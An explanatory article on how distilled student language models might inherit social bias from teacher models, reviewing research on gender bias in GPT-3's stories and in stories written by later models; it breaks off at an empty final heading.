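# How distilled language models inherit social bias from their teachers, and the gender bias in GPT-3's stories

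## Teacher models, student models and social bias

Distillation is the training of one AI model, the student, to reproduce the behaviour of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers widely use distillation for language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Large language models often portray men and women, or people of different races and religions, in systematically different ways, and a student trained on such a model's output may learn these differences along with the teacher's skills. The best-documented case of a biased teacher is GPT-3, a model from 2020 whose stories Li Lucy and David Bamman searched for gender stereotypes. Separate evidence is needed to show whether a student inherits this kind of bias, and how.

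### Language models and GPT-3

A language model is a program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) After "The detective was a", a model might give "man" 10 per cent, "woman" 4 per cent, and divide the rest among thousands of other words. The program writes a whole story by picking a word at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text, and repeating the step with the longer text.

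The model learns its probabilities by predicting the next word throughout a huge body of human writing. After each prediction, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, so that the word that actually came next becomes a little more probable. This procedure doesn't separate facts from habits of speech. If most detectives in the training text are men, a model that predicts the text well will favour "man" when describing a detective.

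*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained on about 300 billion tokens. It had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any comparable earlier model, and could attempt a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training. OpenAI did not publish the model. Instead, from June 2020, customers could send text to the model on OpenAI's machines and receive a continuation. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this arrangement: sales would pay for research, few organisations could afford to run so large a model, and the company could cut off anyone who misused it. In the same announcement, OpenAI acknowledged that its models had biases which would show in the text they produced. By March 2021, more than 300 applications ran on GPT-3, and it was producing 4.5 billion words a day, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑3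 powers the next generation of apps* (2021).

### Why developers train small models on large ones

Large language models are distilled mainly because they are expensive to run. Brown and colleagues listed the expense and inconvenience of running GPT-3 among its limitations and proposed distillation as a remedy, since any one task needs only a few of the model's many skills. Nobody had yet tried it on a model of that size. In the next paragraph, they listed another limitation, that GPT-3 "retains the biases of the data it has been trained on", but they did not connect the two.

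A large model can also replace human writers as a source of training material. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had GPT-3 write 6.46 million statements of everyday cause and effect, for example that a person who starts running gets in shape. They estimated that this cost about $6,000, and that paying people to write a collection less than a tenth of the size would have cost about $40,000. They then used GPT-3's statements to train a student model a hundred times smaller than GPT-3.

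Human raters accepted 78.4 per cent of this student's inferences and 73.3 per cent of GPT-3's. The student's figure rose to 87.5 per cent when a filter had first removed the poorer statements from the training text. A student can therefore do better than its teacher on the task it trained for, and there is no obvious reason why its biases should match the teacher's exactly.

### What a teacher can hand over

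*A Survey on Knowledge Distillation of Large Language Models* (2024) lists six ways of extracting knowledge from a teacher. For studying bias, it is enough to distinguish the three main things a student can train on.

It may train on word probabilities. Suppose a phone maker wants a keyboard that suggests the next word. A large model supplies, for each position in a text, its probability for every possible next word, and the small model in the phone trains to match the whole list. The usual measure of the mismatch, which training makes as small as possible, is the cross-entropy

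H(P_t, P_s) = −Σ P_t(y) log P_s(y),

where P_t(y) is the teacher's probability for the word y, P_s(y) is the student's, and the sum runs over all words. For a given teacher it is smallest when the two lists agree. If the teacher puts "she" at 70 per cent and "he" at 20 after "The nurse said that", one such example hands the student both numbers.

A student model may train on text written by its teacher, known as synthetic data. A shop that wants a small chatbot for its website could have a large model write thousands of customer questions with replies, then train the small model on them as if people had written them. At each point, the text contains only the word that the teacher happened to pick, and training makes that word more probable for the student. The teacher's 70 and 20 per cent appear only as frequencies across many examples. West and colleagues point out that, with enough freely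 sampled text, this training has the same target as the formula above.

Developers seldom sample from a teacher's full probability distribution. West and colleagues used a common setting that keeps only the most probable words, just enough to make up 90 per cent of the total probability, and discards the rest. This could make the training text more one-sided than the teacher's probabilities. For example, if a teacher gives "she" 92 per cent and "he" 5 per cent, the setting discards "he", and the text contains "she" every time.

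A student model may also train on labels from the teacher. A newspaper that wants to screen reader comments could ask a large model to label 50,000 of them as abusive or acceptable, then train a small filter on those labels. People may have written all the comments, with the teacher supplying only the labels. A bias in the labels, such as a tendency to mark one group's dialect as abusive, would not be visible in any single comment.

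An outsider can get text, labels and probabilities from a model whose developer has published it. A closed commercial model supplies text, and customers can easily get labels by asking for a one-word verdict, though the leading developers' terms of service forbid using this output to build competing models. Probabilities are harder to get. West and colleagues chose to work with text partly because GPT-3's full probabilities were not available to them. *A Comprehensive Survey on Knowledge Distillation* (2025) describes the same restriction for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini, and calls distillation "black-box" when it can use only the teacher's predictions.

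The position in late 2026 is much the same. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* documents an option that returns the probability of each word in an answer. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, the option works only when the customer switches off the model's reasoning, the hidden working that precedes an answer. The small GPT-6 Luna allows this. OpenAI's guide to reasoning models states that the flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, rejects requests to switch off reasoning, so it should return no probabilities. Its raw reasoning is also hidden, so outsiders see only the finished answer. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* describes an interface to its Claude models that ignores requests for probabilities and leaves the field empty.

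When a closed model's probabilities are unavailable, researchers can train an open model to imitate it and then distil a student from the open model's probabilities, as in *Knowledge Distillation of Black-Box Large Language Models* (2024). A bias in the student could then come from either teacher.

These limits also affect anyone who wants to check a teacher for bias. Some measures need the model's probabilities and others need only its text, so outsiders must rely on the text-based measures for most closed models.

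### Social bias and representational harm

Social bias, in a working definition, is a systematic difference in how a model portrays or treats social groups that the task does not justify. Gallegos, Rossi and colleagues (2023), in *Bias and Fairness in Large Language Models*, tie the term more closely to history. For them it covers "disparate treatment or outcomes between social groups" that arise from long-standing inequalities of power. They also give a formula for fairness between groups. Some measured outcome M, such as an error rate, should differ between any two groups G and G′ by no more than a small amount ε:

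|M(G) − M(G′)| ≤ ε.

The formula is exact, but somebody has to choose M and ε and decide which differences a task justifies. Stories about childbirth, for example, will mention women more often than men, and few readers would call that a bias. Gallegos and colleagues say that "bias" is a normative term whose meaning varies with context and culture.

Researchers commonly divide the resulting harms into allocational and representational, a distinction that *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) takes from the scholar Kate Crawford. Allocational harm occurs when a system denies people a job, a loan or a service. Representational harm occurs when a system portrays a group in a stereotyped or demeaning way, or leaves it out. Sources differ on how to classify poorer service for some groups. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts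 it as a third category, while Gallegos and colleagues place it under representational harm.

Research on bias in language technology has concentrated on how systems portray social groups. *Language (Technology) is Power* (2020) sorted the field's papers by the harm their techniques addressed and listed about fifty under stereotyping and four under allocational harms.

Tests of language models measure bias in three forms, and Brown and colleagues' own examination of GPT-3 happens to illustrate each.

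"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" compares the probabilities GPT-3 gives to male words such as "man" and female words such as "woman" after openings such as "The detective was a", using 388 occupations. Male words were more probable for 83 per cent of the occupations. The average logarithm of the female-to-male probability ratio was −1.11. If the logarithm is natural, male words were typically about three times as probable as female words. With "competent" added, as in "The competent detective was a", the average fell to −2.14, or more than eight times as probable on the same assumption. With "incompetent" it was −1.15, almost the same as with no adjective.

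The researchers had GPT-3 complete openings such as "He was very" and "She was very" 800 times each, and counted the descriptive words. The words most skewed towards women included "beautiful" (158 occurrences) and "gorgeous" (28). On average, a descriptive word occurred about 24 times in the texts about women. The words most skewed towards men were more varied, and included "large", "lazy" and "personable".

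Social bias can appear in how a model treats a group when making a decision, such as sorting job applications. In the closest test in the GPT-3 paper, the model must work out whom a pronoun refers to. For example, "she" could refer to either person in a sentence about an advisor and an advisee. When the right answer was the person named by occupation, GPT-3 was correct for 81.7 per cent of female pronouns and 76.7 per cent of male ones. No smaller version of the model did better with female pronouns than with male ones.

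On this test, the same model whose probabilities linked most occupations to men was slightly more accurate about women at work. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* calls allocational bias a direct consequence of representational bias, but results like these are a reason to measure each form separately. The same applies to distillation, because a student could inherit its teacher's way of describing women and still make even-handed decisions, or the reverse.

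### Three claims in a chain

To say that a student has inherited a bias is to make three claims:

1. The teacher has the bias.
2. The training signal (the probabilities, text or labels that the student trains on) carries it.
3. The student shows the bias because of that signal.

Many texts on the subject show that the teacher is biased, but assume that the bias appears in the student's training data and that any bias in the student came from the teacher. Either assumption can be wrong. A teacher may dwell on women's looks in its stories, but a student trained only on its answers about tax law may never be exposed to that habit, at least in any form a reader could see. A student that does show a stereotype may also have learned it elsewhere. West and colleagues' student started out as GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model that had already been trained on a large amount of web text before it was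 trained on GPT-3's sentences. Brown and colleagues' summary of their findings, that "internet-trained models have internet-scale biases", applies to students as well. Attributing a student's bias to its teacher therefore requires a comparison with a similar student that did not receive the teacher's signal.

West and colleagues knew that GPT-3 could produce biased text, but argued that the risk was small because their prompts kept it to simple, anonymous situations. They read 100 of the generated statements and found nothing seriously harmful apart from one with adult content. That is a reasonable check for offensive material but a weak one for bias. More than 880,000 of the statements concern how other people see a person, where stereotypes would be likely to appear. The final data replace names with "X" but keep pronouns, as in X stealing "his grandfather's sword". A statement that somebody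 seems kind is harmless by itself, so bias would appear only in a count of how often the statements call women kind and men something else, and a sample of 100 is too small for that. They report no test of the student for bias in their discussion of ethics, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-3's stereotypes reached it.

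## The gender bias found in GPT-3's stories

In *Gender and Representation Bias in GPT-3 Generated Stories*, Lucy and Bamman (2021) compared more than 100,000 stories by GPT-3 with passages from published novels. GPT-3's stories about female characters contained more about family and looks, while its stories about male characters contained more about politics and war. The words used for male characters also suggested more power.

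Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 with openings such as "She was very", which call for a description. Lucy and Bamman gave the model ordinary sentences from fiction and let it continue for several pages, which is closer to how a writer or a games company might use it.

### Collecting the stories

The prompts, or opening sentences, for GPT-3's stories came from 402 contemporary novels in English, including bestsellers, Pulitzer Prize winners, books by Black authors, and fiction from outside the United States and Britain. BookNLP, a program that finds the characters in a work of fiction and the words attached to them, identified 2,154 main characters. Each was among the most frequently mentioned 2 per cent of characters in the book and had at least 50 mentions.

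For each character, Lucy and Bamman randomly chose ten sentences of narration that named only that character and contained no "he" or "she". They prompted davinci, the original GPT-3 model, with each sentence five times, producing 107,700 stories averaging about 1,500 tokens.

GPT-3 wrote the stories at a "temperature" of 0.9, a setting that controls how strongly the program favours the most probable words. At 1, the program follows the model's own probabilities, and lower values make likely words even likelier. If the model gives "she" 70 per cent and "he" 20 per cent, a temperature of 0.9 makes "she" about 4 times as likely as "he", instead of 3.5 times. The stories are therefore close to the model's own probabilities, but slightly more one-sided.

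For comparison, Lucy and Bamman took the passage that follows each prompt in the original novel and cut it to the average length of GPT-3's continuations. The human-written and GPT-3 stories therefore share the same character name and first sentence.

### Deciding each character's gender

Fictional characters seldom state their gender, and GPT-3 could change the gender that a character had in the book. Lucy and Bamman therefore inferred gender from the text in three steps:

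1. If at least 75 per cent of a character's pronouns were "she" or "her", they labelled the character feminine. The same rule with "he" and "his" gave the label masculine.
2. If a character had no pronouns, they looked for a title such as "Mrs" or "Mr".
3. If there was no title either, they looked up the name in US birth records from 1990 to 2019. They accepted a gender if at least 90 per cent of the babies with that name had it.

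About 48 per cent of the 734,560 characters had no pronouns. Most of the main characters did, so the first step settled their gender.

Male characters outnumbered female ones in both the stories and the books. Fiction has long had this imbalance. *The Transformation of Gender in English-Language Fiction* (Underwood, Bamman and Lee, 2018) examined 104,000 works, mostly from the late eighteenth century onwards. Women received only a quarter to a third of the words describing characters in books by men, but the split was much closer to equal in books by women.

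The first step depends on a program that links each pronoun to the person it refers to, and such programs make many mistakes. Lucy and Bamman used one that Bamman, Lewke and Mansoor (2019) developed in *An Annotated Dataset of Coreference in English Literature*. It was trained on passages from 100 works of fiction dating from 1719 to 1922. On similar passages it scored 68.1 out of 100, with penalties for both missed and false links. It may do worse on modern novels and GPT-3's prose.

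Random mistakes would mix up the words for men and women and make the differences look smaller than they are. Biased mistakes could create differences. For example, if a story mentions a general and a nurse, and the program tends to link any unclear "he" to the general, it will find more male generals than the stories contain. Lucy and Bamman acknowledge that these programs have gender biases. The 75 per cent rule gives some protection, since a few wrong links will rarely change a character's label. Labelling a character is also easier than linking every pronoun correctly. Underwood and colleagues report that when an earlier version of BookNLP labelled a character as a woman, it was right 94.7 per cent of the time.

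The results reveal very little about nonbinary characters. A character with mixed pronouns might be genderfluid, or the program might have confused two people, and Lucy and Bamman did not try to separate these cases. Such programs also have trouble with singular "they". *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) tested several on texts that include many people with pronouns other than "he" and "she", and found that they scored low partly because they missed those pronouns.

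### Matched stories

Novelists may put women in different scenes from men. If a prompt about Anna mentions her baby and one about James mentions his regiment, GPT-3 could continue both faithfully and still produce a large gender difference, which would come from the novelists' sentences used as prompts.

Lucy and Bamman dealt with this by using prompts whose main character GPT-3 had made female in some stories and male in others. One prompt, from Mahasweta Devi's *Imaginary Maps*, reads "Douloti understood some and didn't understand some." GPT-3 continued with "he" in one story and "she" in another. Lucy and Bamman randomly paired female and male versions from the same prompt, leaving out characters whose gender they had inferred from the name. This gave 7,334 paired stories. Both stories in a pair have the same prompt, so the prompt cannot explain a consistent difference between the female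 and male versions.

The matched stories do not show that the character's gender caused the difference. GPT-3 writes one word at a time, and the first pronoun may appear only after a sentence or two. If the story is already set on a battlefield by then, "he" becomes more probable. Some of the association may therefore come from the topic influencing the gender. Lucy and Bamman conclude that GPT-3 "has internally linked stereotypical contexts to gender", which is consistent with influence in either direction, and they leave the causal question to later work. The direction hardly matters for a student model trained on the stories, because the text contains the same association either way.

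### Differences in topic

The first measure compares what the stories are about. Lucy and Bamman removed the characters' names, then used a topic model, an algorithm that groups words which tend to occur in the same texts, to find 50 topics. The algorithm describes each story as a mixture of these topics, for example 6 per cent family and 3 per cent politics. The researchers name the topics themselves after looking at the words in each group.

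For each topic t they calculated

ΔT(t) = P(t|F) − P(t|M),

where P(t|F) is the topic's average share of the stories with a female main character and P(t|M) is its average share of those with a male one. A positive number means that the topic takes up more of the stories about female characters. These six topics had the largest differences:

| Topic | Some typical words | All GPT-3 stories | Matched stories |
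|---|---|---|---|
| Life | really, time, want, feel | +0.018 | +0.010 |
| Family | baby, sister, child, mom | +0.014 | +0.007 |
| Appearance | woman, girl, hair, face | +0.007 | +0.006 |
| Politics | people, country, government | −0.008 | −0.003 |
| War | men, soldiers, enemy, battle | −0.008 | −0.006 |
| Machines | plane, ship, pilot, computer | −0.008 | −0.004 |

The differences are small. In a story of 1,000 words, +0.014 means about 14 more words on family when the main character is female, or about 7 more in the matched stories. For politics, the difference is 8 words in all stories and 3 in the matched ones. Nobody could detect this by reading one story. All six differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance is an unlikely explanation, but with so many stories even a small difference can be significant.

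Still, a difference of 14 words in 1,000 is considerable for a single topic. If all 50 topics had equal shares, each would take up only 2 per cent of a story, or 20 words in 1,000.

The family difference is half as large in the matched stories, and the politics difference shrinks by more than half. The content of the prompts probably explains much of the reduction, although the matched stories are also unusual because they include only characters whose gender varied between GPT-3's stories. The appearance difference barely changes, but it may be partly an artefact because the two most typical words in that topic are "woman" and "girl". A story about a woman is likely to use those words whether or not it describes her looks. Similarly, the most typical word in the war topic is "men".

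Lucy and Bamman also looked at prompts that were already about family or politics. GPT-3's stories stayed on the subject of family more when the main character was female, and on politics more when the character was male. On average, a story that opens with a woman in government would therefore drift away from government sooner than one with a similar opening about a man.

### Measuring appearance, intellect and power

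A topic describes a whole story, so a story about a woman may have war as a topic because her husband fights in one. The second measure therefore counts only the verbs and adjectives that describe the main character, such as "ordered" in "she ordered" or "tired" in "tired Maria". It excludes words in the prompt.

Lucy and Bamman scored these words against existing lists. They used 201 words about beauty and sex for appearance, and 98 words for intellect. They used two lists for power, one with 113 words for strength and dominance and the other with 141 words for weakness, dependence, submission and fear. The appearance and power lists come from *Shirtless and Dangerous* (2016), in which Fast, Vachovsky and Bernstein studied 1.8 billion words of amateur fiction on the website Wattpad. They paid online workers to rate how closely each of the 2,000 most common verbs and adjectives related to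 categories such as "strong" and "submissive".

Lucy and Bamman used word vectors because counting only the listed words would miss related ones. A word vector is a list of numbers, here 100, that an algorithm assigns to a word based on the contexts in which it occurs, so words that occur in similar contexts get similar vectors. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. A word's score for appearance or intellect is its average similarity to the words on the corresponding list.

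That method works badly for power, because opposites such as "strong" and "weak" occur in similar contexts and have similar vectors. Lucy and Bamman therefore used a method from An, Kwak and Ahn (2018), in *SemAxis*. They averaged the vectors of the strong words, averaged those of the weak words, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is a direction that runs from weak to strong, called a semantic axis. The power score of a word x is

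S(x) = cos(x, average of strong words − average of weak words).

A toy example with two numbers per word shows why the subtraction helps. Suppose the strong words are "mighty" (1, 4) and "commanding" (3, 4), with an average of (2, 4). The weak words are "feeble" (−1, 4) and "timid" (−3, 4), with an average of (−2, 4). Subtracting the weak average from the strong average gives the axis (4, 0). The second number, which is the same for all four words, cancels out.

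| Word | Vector | Similarity to strong average | Similarity to weak average | Power score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordered | (3, 4) | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.6 |
| walked | (0, 5) | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0 |
| trembled | (−3, 4) | 0.45 | 0.98 | −0.6 |

If words were scored only by their similarity to the strong words, "walked" would score almost as high as "ordered". On the axis, "walked" scores 0, as a neutral word should. If the women in a set of stories mostly "trembled" and "walked" while the men "ordered" and "walked", the men would have the higher average score.

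Finally, Lucy and Bamman put the scores on a common scale by subtracting the overall average and dividing by the typical spread. A score therefore shows a group's power relative to the average, not its absolute amount of power.

### What the scores showed

Female characters scored higher than male characters on appearance and lower on power. Both differences persisted in the matched stories, and Lucy and Bamman report that gaps this large would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times.

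Female characters usually scored highest on intellect, contrary to the stereotype, both in books and in GPT-3's stories. The difference was no longer statistically significant in the matched stories, so it may have come from the prompts. However, the matched set is much smaller, so a small difference could have gone undetected.

The appearance scores show that descriptions of female characters were closer to words about appearance than descriptions of male characters were, but they don't measure how much of any description concerned appearance. Later accounts sometimes overstate this result. *Neutrality Bites* (2026), for example, says GPT-3's female characters were "primarily described by their appearance".

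The power score may partly measure gender as well as power. Fast and colleagues took their categories from earlier research on stereotypes in film and television, which linked "strong" and "dominant" mainly to men, and "submissive", "dependent" and "afraid" mainly to women. Lucy and Bamman then trained their word vectors on the same stories and books that they were measuring. If strong words mostly accompany men in those texts, the axis from weak to strong may also run partly from female to male. A verb unrelated to power could then score as powerful because it is often used for men.

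The words chosen for the two ends of an axis can also change the results considerably. An and colleagues tested their method on sentiment by checking how often an axis ranked a positive word above a negative one. The axis built from "good" and "bad" did so 92.4 per cent of the time, and the one built from "happy" and "evil" only 67.2 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Lucy and Bamman's long lists avoid relying on a single pair, but long lists can do worse than a well-chosen pair. Axes built from the most extreme words in two established sentiment lists scored 77.8 and 67.5 per cent. An and colleagues argue that their results should carry over to axes other than sentiment, but they did not test an axis for power.

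These objections make the size of the power difference uncertain. They cast less doubt on the general finding, because the topic measure, which uses neither the lists nor the vectors, also links men to war and politics and women to family.

### Steering the stories with verbs

If a story's opening shapes what follows, a writer might counteract the bias by choosing a stronger opening. Lucy and Bamman tested this with prompts from their collection in which the character was the subject of either a verb of power or a verb of thinking, such as "interpret" or "critique". The power verbs came from a list that other researchers had compiled to study film characters, and the thinking verbs came from a classification that teachers use to assess learning.

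Characters in stories that began with a thinking verb had higher intellect scores. Verbs of power brought no similar increase in power scores. Even when the prompt gave them a verb of power, characters who were not male scored lower on power than male characters did across all prompts.

Lucy and Bamman selected existing sentences rather than swapping verbs within a sentence, so the two groups of prompts may differ in other ways. For example, a character who "critiques" something in a novel may well be a scholar in a university, and the setting could account for the higher intellect score. Even so, a single strong verb in a natural sentence was not enough to close the gap in power over the following pages. Lucy and Bamman suggest that more targeted prompts might work, but add that the people who build these systems should remain responsible for preventing harm.

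### Did GPT-3 copy human fiction or exaggerate it?

The differences between female and male characters in GPT-3's stories resemble those in the novels. Topics that leaned towards women in the novels generally did so in GPT-3's stories too. Across the topics, the correlation between the two sets of differences was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match.

A correlation compares patterns regardless of size. It would be 1 whether every difference in GPT-3's stories were exactly twice as large as in the books or half as large. The correlation of 0.84 is therefore good evidence that GPT-3 reproduced the stereotypes of human fiction, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 exaggerated them. Lucy and Bamman could compare sizes on the word scores, where the differences between women and men were similar in the stories and the books. Characters of both genders had less power and intellect in GPT-3's stories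 than in the books.

The resemblance is unlikely to come from GPT-3 reciting Lucy and Bamman's novels from memory on a large scale. In *Speak, Memory*, Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) tested two later OpenAI models, but not davinci, for memorisation by hiding a character's name in a short passage and asking the model to fill it in. GPT-4 found the right name between 1.7 and 3.3 per cent of the time for bestsellers, Pulitzer nominees, books by Black authors and English-language fiction from other countries, compared with 24.4 per cent for novels published before 1923.

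A better test for exaggeration compares a model's writing with the kind of text it trained on. In *Uncovering Implicit Gender Bias in Narratives through Commonsense Inference*, Huang, Brahman and colleagues (2021) came close to this with the older GPT-2. They trained it further on very short human stories, then had it write 9,796 stories from titles it had not trained on. They could compare each one with a human story of the same title.

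GPT-2's stories had 2,078 female and 3,619 male protagonists, or 57 women for every 100 men. The human stories had 3,127 and 4,231, or 74 women for every 100 men. GPT-2 appears to exaggerate the imbalance in the human stories, but this is uncertain because the program could not determine the protagonist's gender in 42 per cent of GPT-2's stories, compared with 25 per cent of the human ones. Many of the stories it could not classify used "I" or "we" throughout. The true ratio could be different if women were more common among the protagonists of those stories.

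Huang and colleagues were mainly interested in implicit bias. The sentence "Women are weak" is explicitly biased, but a story in which a woman cries may imply the same idea without stating it. They replaced the protagonist's name and pronouns with a neutral placeholder and passed each sentence to COMeT, a model that predicts what an event implies about the people in it. For example, COMeT might infer that a protagonist who makes spaghetti for somebody is friendly.

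They then scored the inferred traits with word lists like Lucy and Bamman's. Female protagonists scored higher on appearance, and the gap between women and men was wider in GPT-2's stories than in the human ones. Male protagonists scored higher on intellect, the opposite of what Lucy and Bamman found. The two studies used different models, stories and methods, so it isn't clear which of these explains the conflicting intellect results, but the appearance results are more consistent.

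Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to guess a protagonist's gender from COMeT's inferences alone. It was right 68.15 per cent of the time, which they considered a sign of significant bias. But 64 per cent of the GPT-2 protagonists with a known gender were male. If the test stories had the same mix, a classifier that always answered "male" would have done nearly as well. The researchers acknowledge that COMeT may also add biases of its own.

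### Stories about brilliant people

*Brilliance Bias in GPT-3* (Shihadeh, Ackerman and colleagues, 2022) tested for a more specific stereotype, that exceptional intelligence is a male trait. The prompts stated the character's gender and intelligence, so the gender came before the rest of the story. This avoids the uncertainty in Lucy and Bamman's matched stories about whether the character's gender influenced the story's content or the reverse.

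The study tested two models, davinci and InstructGPT, and each wrote 3,200 stories. The prompts for davinci combined ten female and ten male names with four descriptions, as in "Chloe is super smart" or "Noah is a genius". InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions, received prompts such as "Write a story about a woman who is a genius", with "man" replacing "woman" in half of them.

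One of InstructGPT's stories about a female genius soon mentions that she was very beautiful and had many suitors, but wanted only her true love. The corresponding story about a man describes a talented inventor who solves people's problems and is rather arrogant. Two stories are weak evidence, so the researchers compared verbs and adjectives across the whole set. InstructGPT's top 15 words for men included "invented", "created" and "developed", while "invents" ranked 21st for women. In both models, the words for men scored higher on power, on dominance and on control over one's own life. The words for women expressed a more positive attitude towards the character.

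Stating that a woman is a genius did not remove the difference, and neither did InstructGPT's extra training, although OpenAI had reported that this training made the model less offensive. The two models received different prompts, so the study can't show whether the training increased or reduced the bias.

The evidence from individual words is weaker. Shihadeh and colleagues picked examples from long lists without testing each word statistically, and some examples contradict the overall pattern. InstructGPT associated "decided" strongly with men, but davinci associated it slightly more with women. InstructGPT also described women as having "outsmarted" someone. The study includes no human stories for comparison, so it cannot show whether the models were more biased than human writers.

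### GPT-3 as a possible teacher

None of these researchers trained a student model. Lucy and Bamman were concerned with people who use GPT-3 to write stories and games. Their study supports the claim that GPT-3 had a gender bias. It also gives an idea of what the training text would contain if someone trained a student on stories like these.

The small differences per story would add up in a student's training text. At 7 extra words per 1,000, a set of 10,000 stories about women, each 1,000 words long, would contain about 70,000 more words on family than an equal set about men. The student trains on all the stories, so a pattern too small for a reader to notice could still affect its probabilities. But the novels had much the same pattern, so it would be hard to separate GPT-3's influence from that of human fiction. The figures also come only from continuations of literary novels, and other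 prompts could give different figures.

Nobody outside OpenAI can now repeat the experiments on the original models. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* announced that davinci and the InstructGPT model from the brilliance study would no longer be available from January 4, 2024, and that requests for davinci would go to a replacement called davinci-002. The withdrawal did not change student models already trained on GPT-3's text. Researchers have moved on to newer models. *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset* (2024) reports similar differences in stories by GPT-3.5, and *Once Upon a Bias* (2026) examines how children's stories by language models change with the child's gender.

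## Gender in stories written by later models

GPT-3's stories had more male characters than female ones. When a user asks a later chatbot for a story about a doctor or a lawyer, the character is usually a woman, but a talking bear is almost never female. A student model trained on a recent model's stories could therefore learn a different gender bias from the one Lucy and Bamman found.

Comparisons of these models with GPT-3 are clearer when they separate how often women appear in the stories, how the stories portray them, and how often a character has no stated gender. A model could make half its doctors women and still mention that each of them has a kind smile. It could also leave every character's gender unstated, for example by writing only "the doctor", but then its stories would have no women in them.

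### How often women appear

In *Unexpected Gender Stereotypes in AI-generated Stories*, Spillner (2024) had GPT-3.5, then the model behind ChatGPT, write about "a day in the life" of people in 66 occupations. People associate half of these occupations with men and half with women, so a model should produce roughly as many men as women whether it copied these stereotypes or ignored them.

Spillner collected 2,102 stories written by GPT-3.5 and analysed 27 for each occupation, or 1,782 in all. The main character was female in 1,171 of them (66 per cent) and male in 609.

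GPT-3.5 often put women in prestigious jobs that people associate with men. Women were 97 per cent of its doctors, and at least 80 per cent of its lawyers, dentists, astronauts and research scientists. Chefs, pilots and professors were split almost evenly, while carpenters and butchers were male even more often than the human ratings would suggest. The model put hardly any men in jobs that people associate with women, and all but five of those occupations had no male characters.

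Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *More Women, Same Stereotypes*, found the same tendency in ten models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model wrote 75 story openings for each of 106 occupations. Women typically made up from 65 to more than 80 per cent of the characters, depending on the model. Across the ten models, women made up at least 80 per cent of the characters in 35 occupations, while men did so in only five.

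Yet the ranking of occupations by share of women remained stereotypical. For example, if women in a model's stories went from 5 to 30 per cent of carpenters, from 10 to 60 per cent of pilots and from 90 to 99 per cent of nurses, there would be far more women, but carpenters would still be the most male group and nurses the most female.

Chen and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of items at a time:

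τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs.

The score is 1 if the two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. All ten models' rankings of occupations were closer to people's stereotypes than to US employment statistics, though sometimes only slightly. GPT-4o scored 0.57 against the stereotypes and 0.54 against the statistics, which means that about 78 and 77 per cent of the pairs of occupations were in the same order. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 0.64 and 0.54.

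A likely cause of the extra women is the training a model gets after it has learned to predict text, when developers train it on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its own answers. Spillner suggests that the raters may have corrected familiar stereotypes, such as the male doctor, but overlooked others, such as the male carpenter. That would explain the pattern, but Spillner acknowledges that a similar pattern in the short stories GPT-3.5 was trained on would also explain it.

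Chen and colleagues tried to test the explanation by giving the same task to GPT-2 XL, which had no such training. Its protagonists were male in 82 per cent of the stories. But GPT-2 XL is also much older and smaller than GPT-4o and learned from different text, so any of these differences could explain the result. A stronger test would compare one model before and after the extra training.

It is also unclear what the right share of women would be. Stories could match the workforce, in which case most carpenters would be men, or they could divide every occupation equally. The models match neither standard. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) audited imaginary workers that four models created for 41 occupations. Compared with the US workforce, women were modestly over-represented, while men were most over-represented among truck drivers, construction workers and electricians. Hispanic workers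 were over-represented by 17 percentage points and Asian workers by 12, while Black workers were under-represented by 9.

### How the models describe the additional women

In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) examined whether models describe men and women alike once women are in the majority. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 70B write biographies and personas (profiles of imaginary people) for 63 occupations, using prompts that did not state a gender. Women again outnumbered men on average, though not among plumbers or carpenters. The texts by GPT-3.5 and Llama included no nonbinary people.

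The researchers then looked for words that were unusually common in the texts about one gender. They did this separately for each occupation, since otherwise a word such as "patients" could seem associated with women just because more of the nurses were women.

They also needed a standard of comparison, so they had the models write a second set of texts with prompts that did state the gender, such as "a doctor who is a woman". For the distinctive words S from the first set, they calculated

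Δ(S) = d(S, F) − d(S, M).

F contains the distinctive words from texts whose prompts asked for a woman, and M contains those from texts whose prompts asked for a man. To find d(S, F), the researchers measured the distance between the vector of each word in S and that of the most similar word in F, then averaged the distances. A negative score means that the words in S are closer to F than to M. If a model described women and men in the same way, both would have the same score.

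In all three models, the scores for women and men differed by more than chance would explain. Characters that the models introduced unprompted resembled the characters of the same gender that they wrote on request. On average, this resemblance was stronger in GPT-4o mini than in GPT-3.5, even though GPT-4o mini is newer and wrote about women more often.

The score shows that the vocabularies differ, but words like "wife" and "husband" could produce a difference without any stereotype. Mickel and colleagues therefore read the words and grouped them. Words about care, empathy and looks were distinctive of women in more occupations than they were of men. Family words were more often distinctive of men, whereas GPT-3's stories had linked family to women. Researchers' expectations can influence how they sort words by hand. For the published version, Mickel and colleagues used an algorithm to group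 the words, and on their conference poster they draw the milder conclusion that some of the distinctive words match known stereotypes.

When a model writes about more women, it can also produce more stereotypes about them, even if the rate of stereotyping stays the same. If 30 per cent of a model's biographies of women emphasise their empathy, a set with 300 women contains 90 such biographies, and a set with 700 contains 210. Mickel and colleagues warn that new models trained on this kind of text may absorb the stereotypes, but they did not train one to test this.

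### Bedtime stories for daughters and sons

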